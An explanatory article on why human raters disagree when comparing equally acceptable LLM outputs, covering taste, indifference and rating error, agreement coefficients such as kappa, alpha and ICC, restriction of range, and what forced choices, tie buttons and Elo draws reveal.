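# Interpreting evaluator disagreement when several LLM outputs are equally acceptable

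## How a spread of preferences arises

In human preference evaluation, people (*raters*) read several texts (*outputs*) that large language models wrote in answer to the same prompt, and say which is better. Developers use the results to rank models and to train a reward model, which learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Its scores then guide further training of the language models. Sometimes an *automated judge*, either a language model or a reward model, compares the outputs instead of a rater.

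On many prompts, no output gets most of the raters' choices, and the choices *spread* over several outputs. The same vote counts can arise because raters want different things, because they see no difference between the outputs, or because some of them clicked without reading. If tastes differ, a developer might offer more than one style. If raters see no difference, any of them will do. If some raters were careless, the study needs fixing.

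### Ways of comparing outputs

In the simplest format, raters pick the best of several outputs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, where 15,000 people in five countries chose one of four outputs for each prompt. Each choice records the rater's favourite but not what the rater thought of the other three.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges two outputs side by side. On LMArena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes, users compare two anonymous outputs and can vote for the better one, call a tie, or say both are bad. In a *forced choice*, the rater must pick one output. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines a preference function that equals 1 if the rater prefers one output, −1 if the rater prefers the other, and 0 if the rater is indifferent, a value that a forced choice cannot record.

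In some pairwise studies, raters also report how strong their preference is. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, used a six-step scale from "much better" for one output to "much better" for the other, with no tie in the middle. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-step scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Finally, raters can score each output on a scale. Scores and pairwise comparisons often rank outputs differently. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored outputs from 1 to 7, once individually and once in pairs. The two sets of scores gave inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to raters attending to different qualities when they see outputs together. So the spread of preferences depends partly on the format, and a different format might have made it wider or narrower.

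### Forty raters and a condolence note

In an invented example, four models each answer the prompt "Write a two-sentence note to a colleague whose father has died". Forty raters each pick the best of the four outputs, and A, B, C and D receive 11, 10, 10 and 9 votes. In a separate forced choice between A and B, the same raters split 20 to 20.

A leaderboard would put A first, but by only one vote. If all forty raters had picked at random, each output would have received 10 votes on average, and any given output would have received between 7 and 13 about four times in five. The ranking therefore carries almost no information. How the raters arrived at such an even split is more interesting.

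If all four notes express sympathy, keep to two sentences and suit a workplace, they are *equally acceptable*, meaning that they all meet the purpose of the prompt and no difference in quality between them matters for it. An even vote does not establish this, because twenty raters might find A moving and B offensive while the other twenty find the reverse. Separate evidence is needed, and one way to get it is to ask experts directly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), three experts independently sorted 1,000 outputs, ten for each question, into groups of equal quality, and a majority vote settled the groups. For example, the paper treats two outputs about cleaning a showerhead as equal. Both recommend soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and they differ only in style and optional tips.

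### Acceptable is not the same as preferred

Companies that test food and household products have long had to distinguish acceptance from preference. *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026), from the standards body ASTM International, defines a product as acceptable if it meets a minimum criterion for liking, and as preferred if consumers would tend to choose it over another product. Neither implies the other, since a consumer who picks one of two products may like both or neither. The guide therefore uses a nine-point liking scale to measure acceptance and a choice or ranking to measure preference. In the condolence example, only 11 of the 40 raters picked A, but all 40 might have been content to send it.

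In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge language model outputs for 107 prompts on locally contested subjects such as religion and language policy. Three participants judged each prompt, marking each of three outputs as acceptable or not, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two outputs were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. If only the most accepted output on each prompt is counted, the output in the first position won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14. If every output that a majority accepted is counted, the totals are 79, 80 and 73.

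Outputs tied for first place on 44 of the prompts, so the tie-breaking rule may account for part of the first position's apparent lead. Participants accepted about 65% of the outputs they saw. If they had accepted outputs independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test, which is close to the observed 79%. The study does show that these raters usually found more than one output good enough (they accepted two or three in 70% of their judgements), which a count of winners does not show.

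Whether a reply is acceptable is also a judgement, and raters can differ over it. A rater's *response set* is the set of options that the rater regards as reasonable. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two raters selected all the acceptable replies in each of 400 situations. Their response sets matched exactly in 62% of the situations. This is a strict test, since disagreement about a single reply is enough to prevent a match.

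### Taste, indifference and rating error

*Taste* is a preference among outputs that a rater would express again and that another rater might not share. Zhang and colleagues give an example close to the condolence note. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If A offers a prayer and B does not, 20 raters may prefer A and another 20 may prefer B. If they were asked again a week later, each rater would make the same choice.

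A rater is *indifferent* when they see no difference worth choosing on. If A and B are near paraphrases, raters must still choose one, so they take the first note they read or pick at random. Forty random choices split 20 to 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about three votes. If the same raters chose again a week later, the totals would probably be similar, but many raters would have changed their choice.

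Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give without holding an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an extreme case in a public dataset, where one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Raters often declare a tie when the format allows it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs of models with close to even records against each other on LMArena's leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. However, a tie need not mean that two models are equally good. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), the difficulty and subjectivity of the user's query predict a draw better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does.

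A rater may also be torn between two outputs, finding A warmer and B more tactful and caring about both qualities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models this inner conflict separately from indifference, because a torn rater does see differences that matter. The boundary between indifference and taste is also gradual. When raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons, they favoured the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect from a gradual boundary.

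A *rating error* occurs when inattention, misreading or unclear instructions lead a rater to give a response that does not reflect their considered judgement. Such errors are common enough that studies plan for them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Random clicking can turn a clear preference into a 20 to 20 split only when nearly everyone does it. If every careful reader preferred A and a quarter of raters clicked at random, A would still win about 35 votes to 5. Other kinds of error can produce an even split more easily. Raters who always choose the note on the left will split evenly if the study shuffles the order. Unclear instructions can also divide raters. If "best" means "most comforting" to half of them and "best written" to the other half, their votes will look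 just like a difference in taste. These raters would also repeat their answers a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this problem, since each rater consistently answers a question that the study did not mean to ask.

Their classification of responses is close to the one here: "non-attitudes" correspond roughly to indifference, "measurement artifacts" to error and "genuine preferences" to taste. They add a fourth category, the "constructed preference", which a person forms on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. Of 44 cases in which a rater's score for an identical exchange moved by 15 points or more, they attribute 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed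 preferences, 4 to artifacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions are a poor guide to raters in general, because the sample included only unstable scores and so excluded stable tastes.

Several causes can affect the votes on a single prompt. Among the forty raters, 12 might have a stable taste for A and 8 for B, while 14 see no difference and 6 are not paying attention. The last two groups contribute 20 more or less random votes. If those fall 8 to A and 12 to B, which happens about one time in eight, the total is 20 to 20, which hides the three-to-two preference for A among the raters who had a preference. The totals alone cannot reveal any of this, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove for anonymous forced choices in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*.

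### What differences between the texts contribute

*Output diversity*, meaning how far the outputs differ from one another in content or form, is a property of the texts that one can measure without asking anyone to vote. It does not by itself explain why raters disagree. Four very different notes might leave every rater indifferent, or all forty raters might prefer the same one. Raters forced to choose between two identical notes can still split evenly.

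Raters can show different preferences only when the outputs differ in ways they care about. If none of the four notes mentions faith, a rater who wanted a prayer has no way to show it. Zhang and colleagues found such gaps in practice. They sampled sets of four outputs from each of 21 models and checked which values the sets expressed, using two dimensions from research on values around the world. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an output that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four outputs representing diverse values raised these averages to 60% and 53%. When people chose among outputs that the researchers had selected to differ, their choices varied widely in every country. A study that compares near-identical outputs can therefore miss real differences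 in raters' preferences.

### From noise to human label variation

For decades, researchers who collected human labels treated disagreement as noise. They usually kept the majority label and discarded the rest. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a more refined method to Dawid and Skene in 1979. This method assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each rater has a characteristic pattern of errors, and it estimates both together from the data. Other researchers dropped the items on which raters disagreed, or took a low agreement coefficient, which compares observed agreement with chance, as a sign of bad data.

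This makes sense for a question such as whether a picture contains a bird. For the condolence notes, it implies that one note is truly the best and that at least 29 of the forty raters got it wrong. Pushing for agreement can also spoil the measurement. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who aimed for high agreement when classifying violence on television and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

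Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named the opposing view. *Human label variation* is plausible variation between raters who are giving their best judgement, whether because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, they really disagree or several answers are correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold, and treats errors, such as slips of attention, separately. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for separating variation from error. Raters first explained their labels and later judged whether each explanation supported its label. Labels with a valid explanation count as variation, and those without one count as errors.

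Plank's term covers differences in taste well, but it fits indifference less easily. When two notes are equally good, either pick is valid, but the pick isn't evidence of what the rater wants. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is worth preserving where raters must draw on their own experience and beliefs, as they would with a condolence note, but that some of the disagreement in such tasks is still noise.

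In their survey, Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator (rater) factors. Data factors include ambiguity and missing context, as when the prompt does not say whether the colleague is religious. Task factors include the instructions, the interface and the response format, such as an undefined "best" or the lack of a tie option. Annotator factors include personal values, social background and inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, and stress that the sources interact. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the disagreements they studied to causes outside the rater, such as underspecified tasks and the style of the outputs.

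This scheme identifies the source of a disagreement, not a rater's reasons for choosing. The missing detail about the colleague's religion is a data factor in every case, but raters may choose for different reasons. One may fill the gap with a standing preference for secular notes, which is a matter of taste. Another may decide that the notes are equally good without the detail and pick one anyway. A third may overlook the word "colleague" and judge the notes as if they were for a close friend.

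## Why agreement statistics fall when outputs are equally good

A low agreement coefficient does not necessarily mean the data are bad, because the coefficient also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. The same careful raters can get a high coefficient on outputs that differ clearly in quality and a coefficient near zero on outputs that are equally good.

### How the coefficients work

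Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort the same items into categories. In a pairwise study, each item is a pair of outputs, and the categories might be "first is better" and "second is better". The formula, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes give it in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Chance" here means that each rater keeps their own overall mix of answers but gives them without regard to the item. Two raters who each favour the first output half the time would agree on half the items in this way. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4.

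Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any number of raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and it estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. As Elangovan, Xu and colleagues explain in *Beyond Correlation* (2024), Randolph's kappa instead assumes that all k categories are equally likely, so chance agreement is always 1/k.

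Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two answers that different raters gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two answers in the data set, whichever items they belong to. The distance between two categories is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The distance between two numerical scores is usually their squared difference. Kappa has the same form, and *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) defines it using the disagreement expected from statistically independent raters.

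The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. In the simplest model, which *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) sets out, each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item and a residual that differs from rater to rater. The intraclass correlation is then

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + residual variance)

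This formula equals zero when two scores for the same output are no more alike than two scores for different outputs, and it has no separate term for chance.

### Why one prompt is not enough

In the condolence example, forty raters split 11, 10, 10 and 9 over four notes. Fleiss' kappa would be the same for this vote as for almost any other.

Let n be the number of raters and S the sum of the squared vote shares. With only one item, the pooled mix of answers is simply the vote itself, so chance agreement is S. Observed agreement counts only pairs of different raters, which makes it slightly lower, at (nS − 1)/(n − 1). The difference between the two is −(1 − S)/(n − 1). Dividing by 1 − S gives

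κ = −1 / (n − 1)

The votes cancel out of the formula for kappa. With forty raters, kappa is −0.026 whether they split 11, 10, 10 and 9 or 37, 1, 1 and 1. If all forty choose the same note, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for small samples, is exactly 0 for both splits. Randolph's kappa does depend on the votes, at −0.02 for the nearly even split and 0.81 for the lopsided one, but it only rescales the raw agreement.

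An agreement coefficient becomes informative when raters judge many items, but it still does not show why they disagree. Suppose the forty raters make forced choices between A and B on 100 prompts. In one study, all of them are careful, but they split 20 to 20 on every prompt because their tastes differ. Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. In a second study, everyone clicks at random, and kappa is about 0. In a third, one output is clearly better on each prompt (A on half of them, B on the other half), but a quarter of the raters click at random. The better output wins by 35 votes to 5, and kappa is 0.55. Kappa is therefore much higher in the third study, which has ten careless raters, than in the first, which has none.

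### The same raters on more similar outputs

The intraclass correlation shows why agreement on scores falls when outputs are equally good. If the residual variance is divided into taste and rating error, the reliability of a single rater's score is the variance between outputs divided by the sum of that variance, the taste variance and the error variance. Estimating taste and error separately requires repeated ratings, but invented values are enough to show the effect.

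Suppose raters score outputs on a five-point scale. One set of outputs ranges from poor to excellent, with a variance between outputs of 1.0. Taste adds 0.3 and error adds 0.2, so reliability is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. The same raters then score a set of outputs that are all about equally good, with a variance between outputs of only 0.05. Taste and error still add 0.5, so reliability falls to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09.

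| | Varied outputs | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between outputs | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Variance from taste | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Variance from rating error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reliability of a single rater | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between two raters' scores for the same output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agreement between two raters in a forced choice | 73% | 53% |

The fifth row shows that the raters are no further apart on the second set than on the first, but the outputs are closer in quality. Two raters who disagree by the same amount as before now often choose different outputs, because a small difference of opinion is enough to reverse the order. The last row is based on the assumptions that scores follow a normal distribution and that each rater picks the output they would score higher.

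Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found much the same pattern with real raters. Five experts ranked reports that six AI research systems had written on scientific questions, with two experts judging each comparison. The experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best with the worst. (An automated judge's agreement with the experts rose more, from 43.4% to 83.7%.) The experts' figures are close to the invented ones by luck, not least because these experts could also declare ties. The 600 comparisons were spread over 15 possible pairs of systems, an average of 40 per pair, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger. The best and worst systems differed in purpose and design as well as quality.

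Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*, and it lowers ordinary correlations too. If two sets of scores have only the quality of the outputs in common, their correlation is

r = V / √((V + E₁)(V + E₂))

where V is the variance in quality and E₁ and E₂ are the other variances in each set. Reducing V lowers the correlation even if E₁ and E₂ stay the same. For two raters from the worked example, r falls from 0.67 to 0.09, just as reliability does. The same problem arises in grant review. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which reviewers' estimated reliability is often zero on proposals of similar quality, even though it may be sufficient over the full range.

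*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports low alpha values for two annotators whose scores were close. They rated fact-checking text from three models from 0 to 10 on six qualities, such as the coherence of a justification. Their scores differed by only 0.84 points on average, but alpha ranged from −0.043 to 0.419, with a mean of 0.157. The paper cites alpha's sensitivity to a restricted range of scores as an explanation. Averaging each annotator's scores over the three models before calculating alpha probably lowered it too, because this removed any consistent difference in quality between the models from the variance.

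Some statistics ignore the variance between outputs. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) discusses one of them, r_WG, which compares the variance of the raters' scores for a single output with the variance expected if they did not agree at all. If "no agreement" means that all five points on the scale are equally likely, the expected variance is 2. In the worked example, r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75, for both sets of outputs. This fits the fact that the raters have not changed, but the value depends on how one defines "no agreement".

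### High agreement with a low kappa

In the cases above, raters often disagree about which output is better. Kappa can also be low when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their answers fall into one category.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had two tax-law experts score text that a language model had extracted from Italian court judgments. On one set of scores, the experts agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because they gave almost nothing but 4s and 5s. Fourteen items are enough to reproduce these figures if both experts give a 5 to eleven items, only the first gives a 4 to two others, and only the second gives a 4 to the last, with all other scores being 5s. Each expert then gives a 5 about nine times in ten, so they would agree 80.6% of the time by chance. Kappa is negative because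 their actual agreement is slightly lower than that.

Cohen's kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates, and in a study of equally good outputs that category may be "equally good". Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, showed two annotators 200 pairs of answers that differed mainly in how they displayed their sources. The annotators agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both called 183 of them equivalent. If every disagreement was between "equivalent" and some other label, kappa would be only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues left kappa out for this reason and reported two alternatives. PABAK, which sets chance agreement at one half, was 0.840. Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement low when one category dominates, was 0.918. AC1 adds little here because it is almost identical to the raw agreement.

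Some researchers defend using kappa in such cases. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases. But over 96% of each developer's failures came at the first stage, so the expected match by chance was 93.0%, and kappa was 0.29. The paper calls kappa "more honest" than the raw figure because the high percentage is mostly due to how common first-stage failures are.

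*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports two pairs of judges with almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas. Three language models judged whether answers from medical chatbots suggested resources such as a test or a specialist. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000, while OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375. Nearly all the verdicts were "no", so the difference in kappa comes from the few answers that received a "yes". Kappa is exactly zero whenever one judge gives the same verdict on every item, and Llama probably came close to that.

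Whether a low kappa matters therefore depends on the purpose of the study. Agreement on the common "no" is little help if researchers want to find the rare answers that recommend a specialist, but if they want to know whether two sets of outputs are interchangeable, agreement that nearly all pairs are equivalent is the finding. In both cases, the full table of answers is more informative than any single coefficient.

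### Do fixed thresholds make sense?

Many studies compare their coefficient with a customary minimum. Liu and colleagues use 0.60 for Cohen's kappa and note that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. In the worked example, the raters pass the lower threshold on the varied outputs and fail both on the similar ones. A researcher could get the same raters to 0.80 without training them, by adding enough very good and very bad outputs to raise the variance between outputs to 2.0. On the similar outputs, even training that removed all rating error would raise reliability only to 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, because the differences in taste would remain.

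Elangovan and colleagues show how much a coefficient depends on the mix of items. In a dataset where five people judged how one sentence relates to another, alpha was 0.70 overall but 0.04 on the 16% of items with the least agreement. The low value is expected because they chose these items for their lack of agreement, but the same raters would have had a lower overall alpha on a dataset with more such items.

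Agreement in studies of language model outputs often falls below the thresholds for reasons other than careless annotation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of outputs on a five-point scale. Alpha was only 0.373 for overall similarity. Yet when annotators rated a pair again, the second rating was always within one point of the first. Two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, so this is a loose test, but it suggests that the annotators were fairly consistent with themselves. Alpha was even lower for similarity of meaning, at 0.329, although two annotators were within a point of each other more often (81.5% of the time, against 78.1% for overall similarity). A narrower range of ratings for meaning would explain this.

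Ties can also pull a coefficient below the threshold. Five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared 120 pairs of answers, and alpha was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other chose an answer. Where both chose an answer, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, above the 0.60 threshold. These were probably the easier pairs, so 0.68 overstates their agreement, but annotators clearly chose opposite answers less often than an alpha of 0.47 might suggest.

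Ties may also explain much of the gap between percent agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance. They tested 21 automated judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.511. The 84.9% excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. They describe the three verdicts (A, B and tie) as balanced. If so, chance agreement is about one third, and a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. About half of the gap would then come from the ties and half from the correction for chance.

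Fixed thresholds are easier to defend when a written rule is supposed to settle every item. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had language models label conversations for harassment and other harms, and treated disagreement as evidence of gaps in the definition. When they replaced a one-paragraph definition of harassment with a detailed document, disagreement between two of the models about users' intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. In this setting, low agreement points to a fixable fault. A detailed document could not reduce disagreement about the condolence notes in the same way unless it dictated whether a good note mentions faith.

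A low coefficient is still a reason not to rely on any one rater's label, whatever its cause and whatever threshold is used. On the similar outputs in the worked example, 91% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from that rater's tastes and errors, so ranking the outputs by those scores would show very little about how other people would rank them. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) therefore distinguishes the reliability of one rater's label from that of an average over several raters, which is higher.

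*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, applies this warning to automated judges. Four expert planners assessed 190 items with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, and the paper argues that this level of agreement limits how well any judge can be validated against them. A judge can still score above 0.42 against the experts' majority verdict, which is more dependable than one expert's, and the benchmark's main judge reached a kappa of 0.54. But on 26 items the experts split two against two, so there was no majority verdict to check the judge against.

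Very different situations can produce the same low agreement coefficient. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the intraclass correlation was 0.269, below the paper's 0.40 cutoff for poor reliability. Only about 27% of the variance in ratings came from differences between the responses. The paper attributes the disagreement to the experts' different clinical frameworks, and it has other evidence for this, such as experts who consistently scored low where a colleague scored high. The coefficient alone could not have supported that explanation, because three experts with much milder differences could have produced the same 0.269 on responses that were nearly equal in quality.

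## What a forced choice hides and a tie option recovers

The forty raters split 20 to 20 in the forced choice between condolence notes A and B. If each rater voted once and nobody recorded who cast which vote, this result could mean that their preferences were evenly divided, that none of them had a preference, or that they clicked at random.

Under each explanation, the next rater to arrive picks A with probability ½, so the probability of exactly 20 votes for A is always

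C(40, 20) × (½)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.125

where C(40, 20) is the number of ways to choose which 20 raters vote for A. The vote is therefore no evidence for any of the three explanations over the others. A researcher who thought indifference twice as likely as opposed tastes before the study should still think so afterwards. More raters would not help, since a split of 2,000 to 2,000 would also be equally likely under all three. (This assumes that the study recruits at random from a large pool. If it had deliberately recruited twenty people from each camp, an even split would be certain, but the researcher would then already know about the camps.)

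### The response behind the click

Saravanan and colleagues work out what forced-choice votes leave undetermined. In their model, a rater comparing A with B has one of three responses before voting: A is better (+1), B is better (−1) or neither (0). Zero covers every reason for not choosing, including a tie, an abstention, a refusal and being unable to compare the two. A forced choice doesn't offer this option, so in the model a rater whose response is 0 picks A or B with equal probability.

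Each rater also has a stable type, which determines how likely they are to give each response. The type can reflect the rater's values, their reading of the instructions or anything else that lasts. A rater who always prefers A has an average response of +1, and one who always prefers B has an average of −1. The average is 0 both for a rater who never sees a difference and for one who clicks at random. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

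- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average response across all raters.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between the raters' averages.
- α, the non-binary mass, is the share of responses that are zero.

The earlier mixed group has 12 raters who prefer A, 8 who prefer B, 14 who see no difference and 6 who are not paying attention. For this group, μ is (12 − 8)/40, or 0.1, and α is 14/40, or 0.35. Half of the raters average +1 or −1 and the other half average 0, so τ is 0.5 − 0.1², or 0.49.

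The probability that a randomly drawn rater votes for A is (1 + μ)/2, which is 0.55 for this group. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, because the coin tosses add as many votes to A as to B on average. Enough forced choices will therefore reveal μ, but they only confine the other two quantities to a range:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because zeros pull the average towards zero. If 40% of responses are zero, μ cannot be more than 0.6. Persistent disagreement reaches its limit when each rater always chooses A, always chooses B or never sees a difference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits produces the same distribution of votes, so we cannot use the votes to rule any of them out.

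When μ is 0, α can be anything from 0 to 1. The three explanations of the 20 to 20 split are at the corners of the permitted region. The table shows the expected results for forty raters, first in a forced choice and then with a tie button.

| | μ | τ | α | Forced choice | With a tie button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always want A, half always want B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 to 20 | 20 for A, 20 for B, no ties |
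| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 to 20 | 40 ties |
| Everyone picks A or B at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 to 20 | 20 for A, 20 for B, no ties |

A clear win is ambiguous too. If A beats B by 28 to 12, μ is about 0.4. Perhaps 28 raters prefer A and 12 prefer B. Or perhaps 16 prefer A and the other 24 are indifferent and split their clicks evenly, in which case nobody prefers B. A developer deciding whether to keep B's style for a minority of users needs to know which is true. Only a unanimous result removes the ambiguity, because α and τ must both be 0 when μ is 1 or −1.

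Better statistical methods cannot solve this problem. If two explanations lead to the same distribution of votes, any rule for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, which is no better than a coin toss. This also holds for votes on many prompts, as long as nothing links a rater's votes across prompts.

It is optimistic to assume that indifferent raters choose as evenly as a fair coin. If all forty raters are indifferent, A always appears on the left and 70% of indifferent raters pick the left-hand note, A wins by 28 to 12 although nobody prefers it. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the bias of the coin is unknown, even μ cannot be recovered. Shuffling the order of the notes corrects for a bias towards one side, but not for raters who settle ties by picking the longer note, because the same note is longer wherever it appears.

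### Adding a tie button

If the interface has a tie button, the share of raters who press it is an estimate of α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is an estimate of μ. In the mixed group, the expected counts are about 15 votes for A, 11 for B and 14 ties. With 14 ties among 40 raters, a 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 20% to 50%, which is wide but still much narrower than the range a forced choice leaves open.

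The tie button distinguishes universal indifference from the other two explanations in the table, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because opposed camps and random clicks on A and B both produce 20 votes for each note and no ties. Asking the same raters again separates them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated votes and a tie button together are enough to recover all three quantities.

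The proof assumes that the new button changes only where the zeros go, but careless raters may violate this assumption. If the six inattentive members of the mixed group spread their clicks evenly over all three buttons, the expected result is 14 for A, 10 for B and 16 ties, and some of those ties reflect inattention rather than indifference. Tired raters may also choose a tie when they would have found a preference if pressed.

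Saravanan and colleagues caution that a high τ shows that raters differ in a lasting way, but not why. They add that α combines every reason for not choosing, so a high α does not show that the outputs are equal. They tested their method only on simulated votes, which confirm that the algebra works but cannot show how people use a tie button.

In those simulations, each of 360 comparisons called for one of three actions. The right action was to treat disagreement as noise when τ and α were both low, to personalise when only τ was high, and to ask for more feedback or hold off when α was high. Forced choices alone did about as well as chance at identifying the right action. Adding repeats identified the comparisons that called for personalisation, and adding a tie option identified those that called for more feedback, but only the two together reliably identified all three kinds of comparison.

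The rule for high α is debatable when outputs are equally acceptable. If the raters do not mind which condolence note they get, either note will do, and asking them further questions wastes time. More feedback makes sense if they chose the tie option for some other reason.

### How often raters use the option

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave raters this option on real outputs. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and had them compare 720 pairs of outputs from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Two annotators judged the "quality" of each pair, a word the researchers deliberately left undefined in the instructions, and could answer A, B or "none". About 20% of the answers were "none".

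The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of the pairs. On another 22%, one preferred an output and the other answered "none", so agreement rises to 81% if "none" counts as compatible with any answer. They chose opposite outputs on the remaining 19%.

Since a fifth of all answers were "none", these figures imply that both annotators gave that answer on about 9% of the pairs. If everyone who answered "none" had been forced to choose and had picked at random, the two annotators would have chosen opposite outputs on about a third of the pairs. In nearly half of those disagreements, at least one annotator would have had no preference.

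However, the rise from 59% to 81% overstates the annotators' agreement, because counting "none" as compatible with everything raises agreement even among people who answer at random. Two annotators answering at random with the same mix of answers would give identical answers 36% of the time and compatible ones 68% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement is 0.36 by the strict measure and 0.40 by the lenient one, so the choice of measure makes little difference.

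Whether someone reports a preference also depends on how the study asks. The same annotators scored each output separately from 1 to 5, and Dsouza and Kovatchev compared those scores with each annotator's own side-by-side answers. The two formats gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite results 12% of the time. In the remaining 28%, the annotator showed a preference in one format and none in the other. A tie therefore depends partly on the scale. A rater who gives two outputs 4 out of 5 may still favour one when seeing them side by side, and a rater who scores two outputs differently may have no preference when comparing them directly.

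### What a draw means on a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards offer a tie option on a much larger scale, and their rating systems give ties a specific meaning. Many of these systems come from games such as chess. In the Elo system, a model's expected score against an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

In an Elo rating system, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64, so after a draw it loses 0.14K points and its opponent gains the same amount, where K is a constant that sets the size of each adjustment. The draw counts as evidence that the two models are closer than their ratings suggest.

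That is reasonable in chess, where a weak player has to play well to draw with a strong one. It is less reasonable when a user asks two models for the capital of France, because both will answer correctly and the draw provides almost no information about which model is better at anything else.

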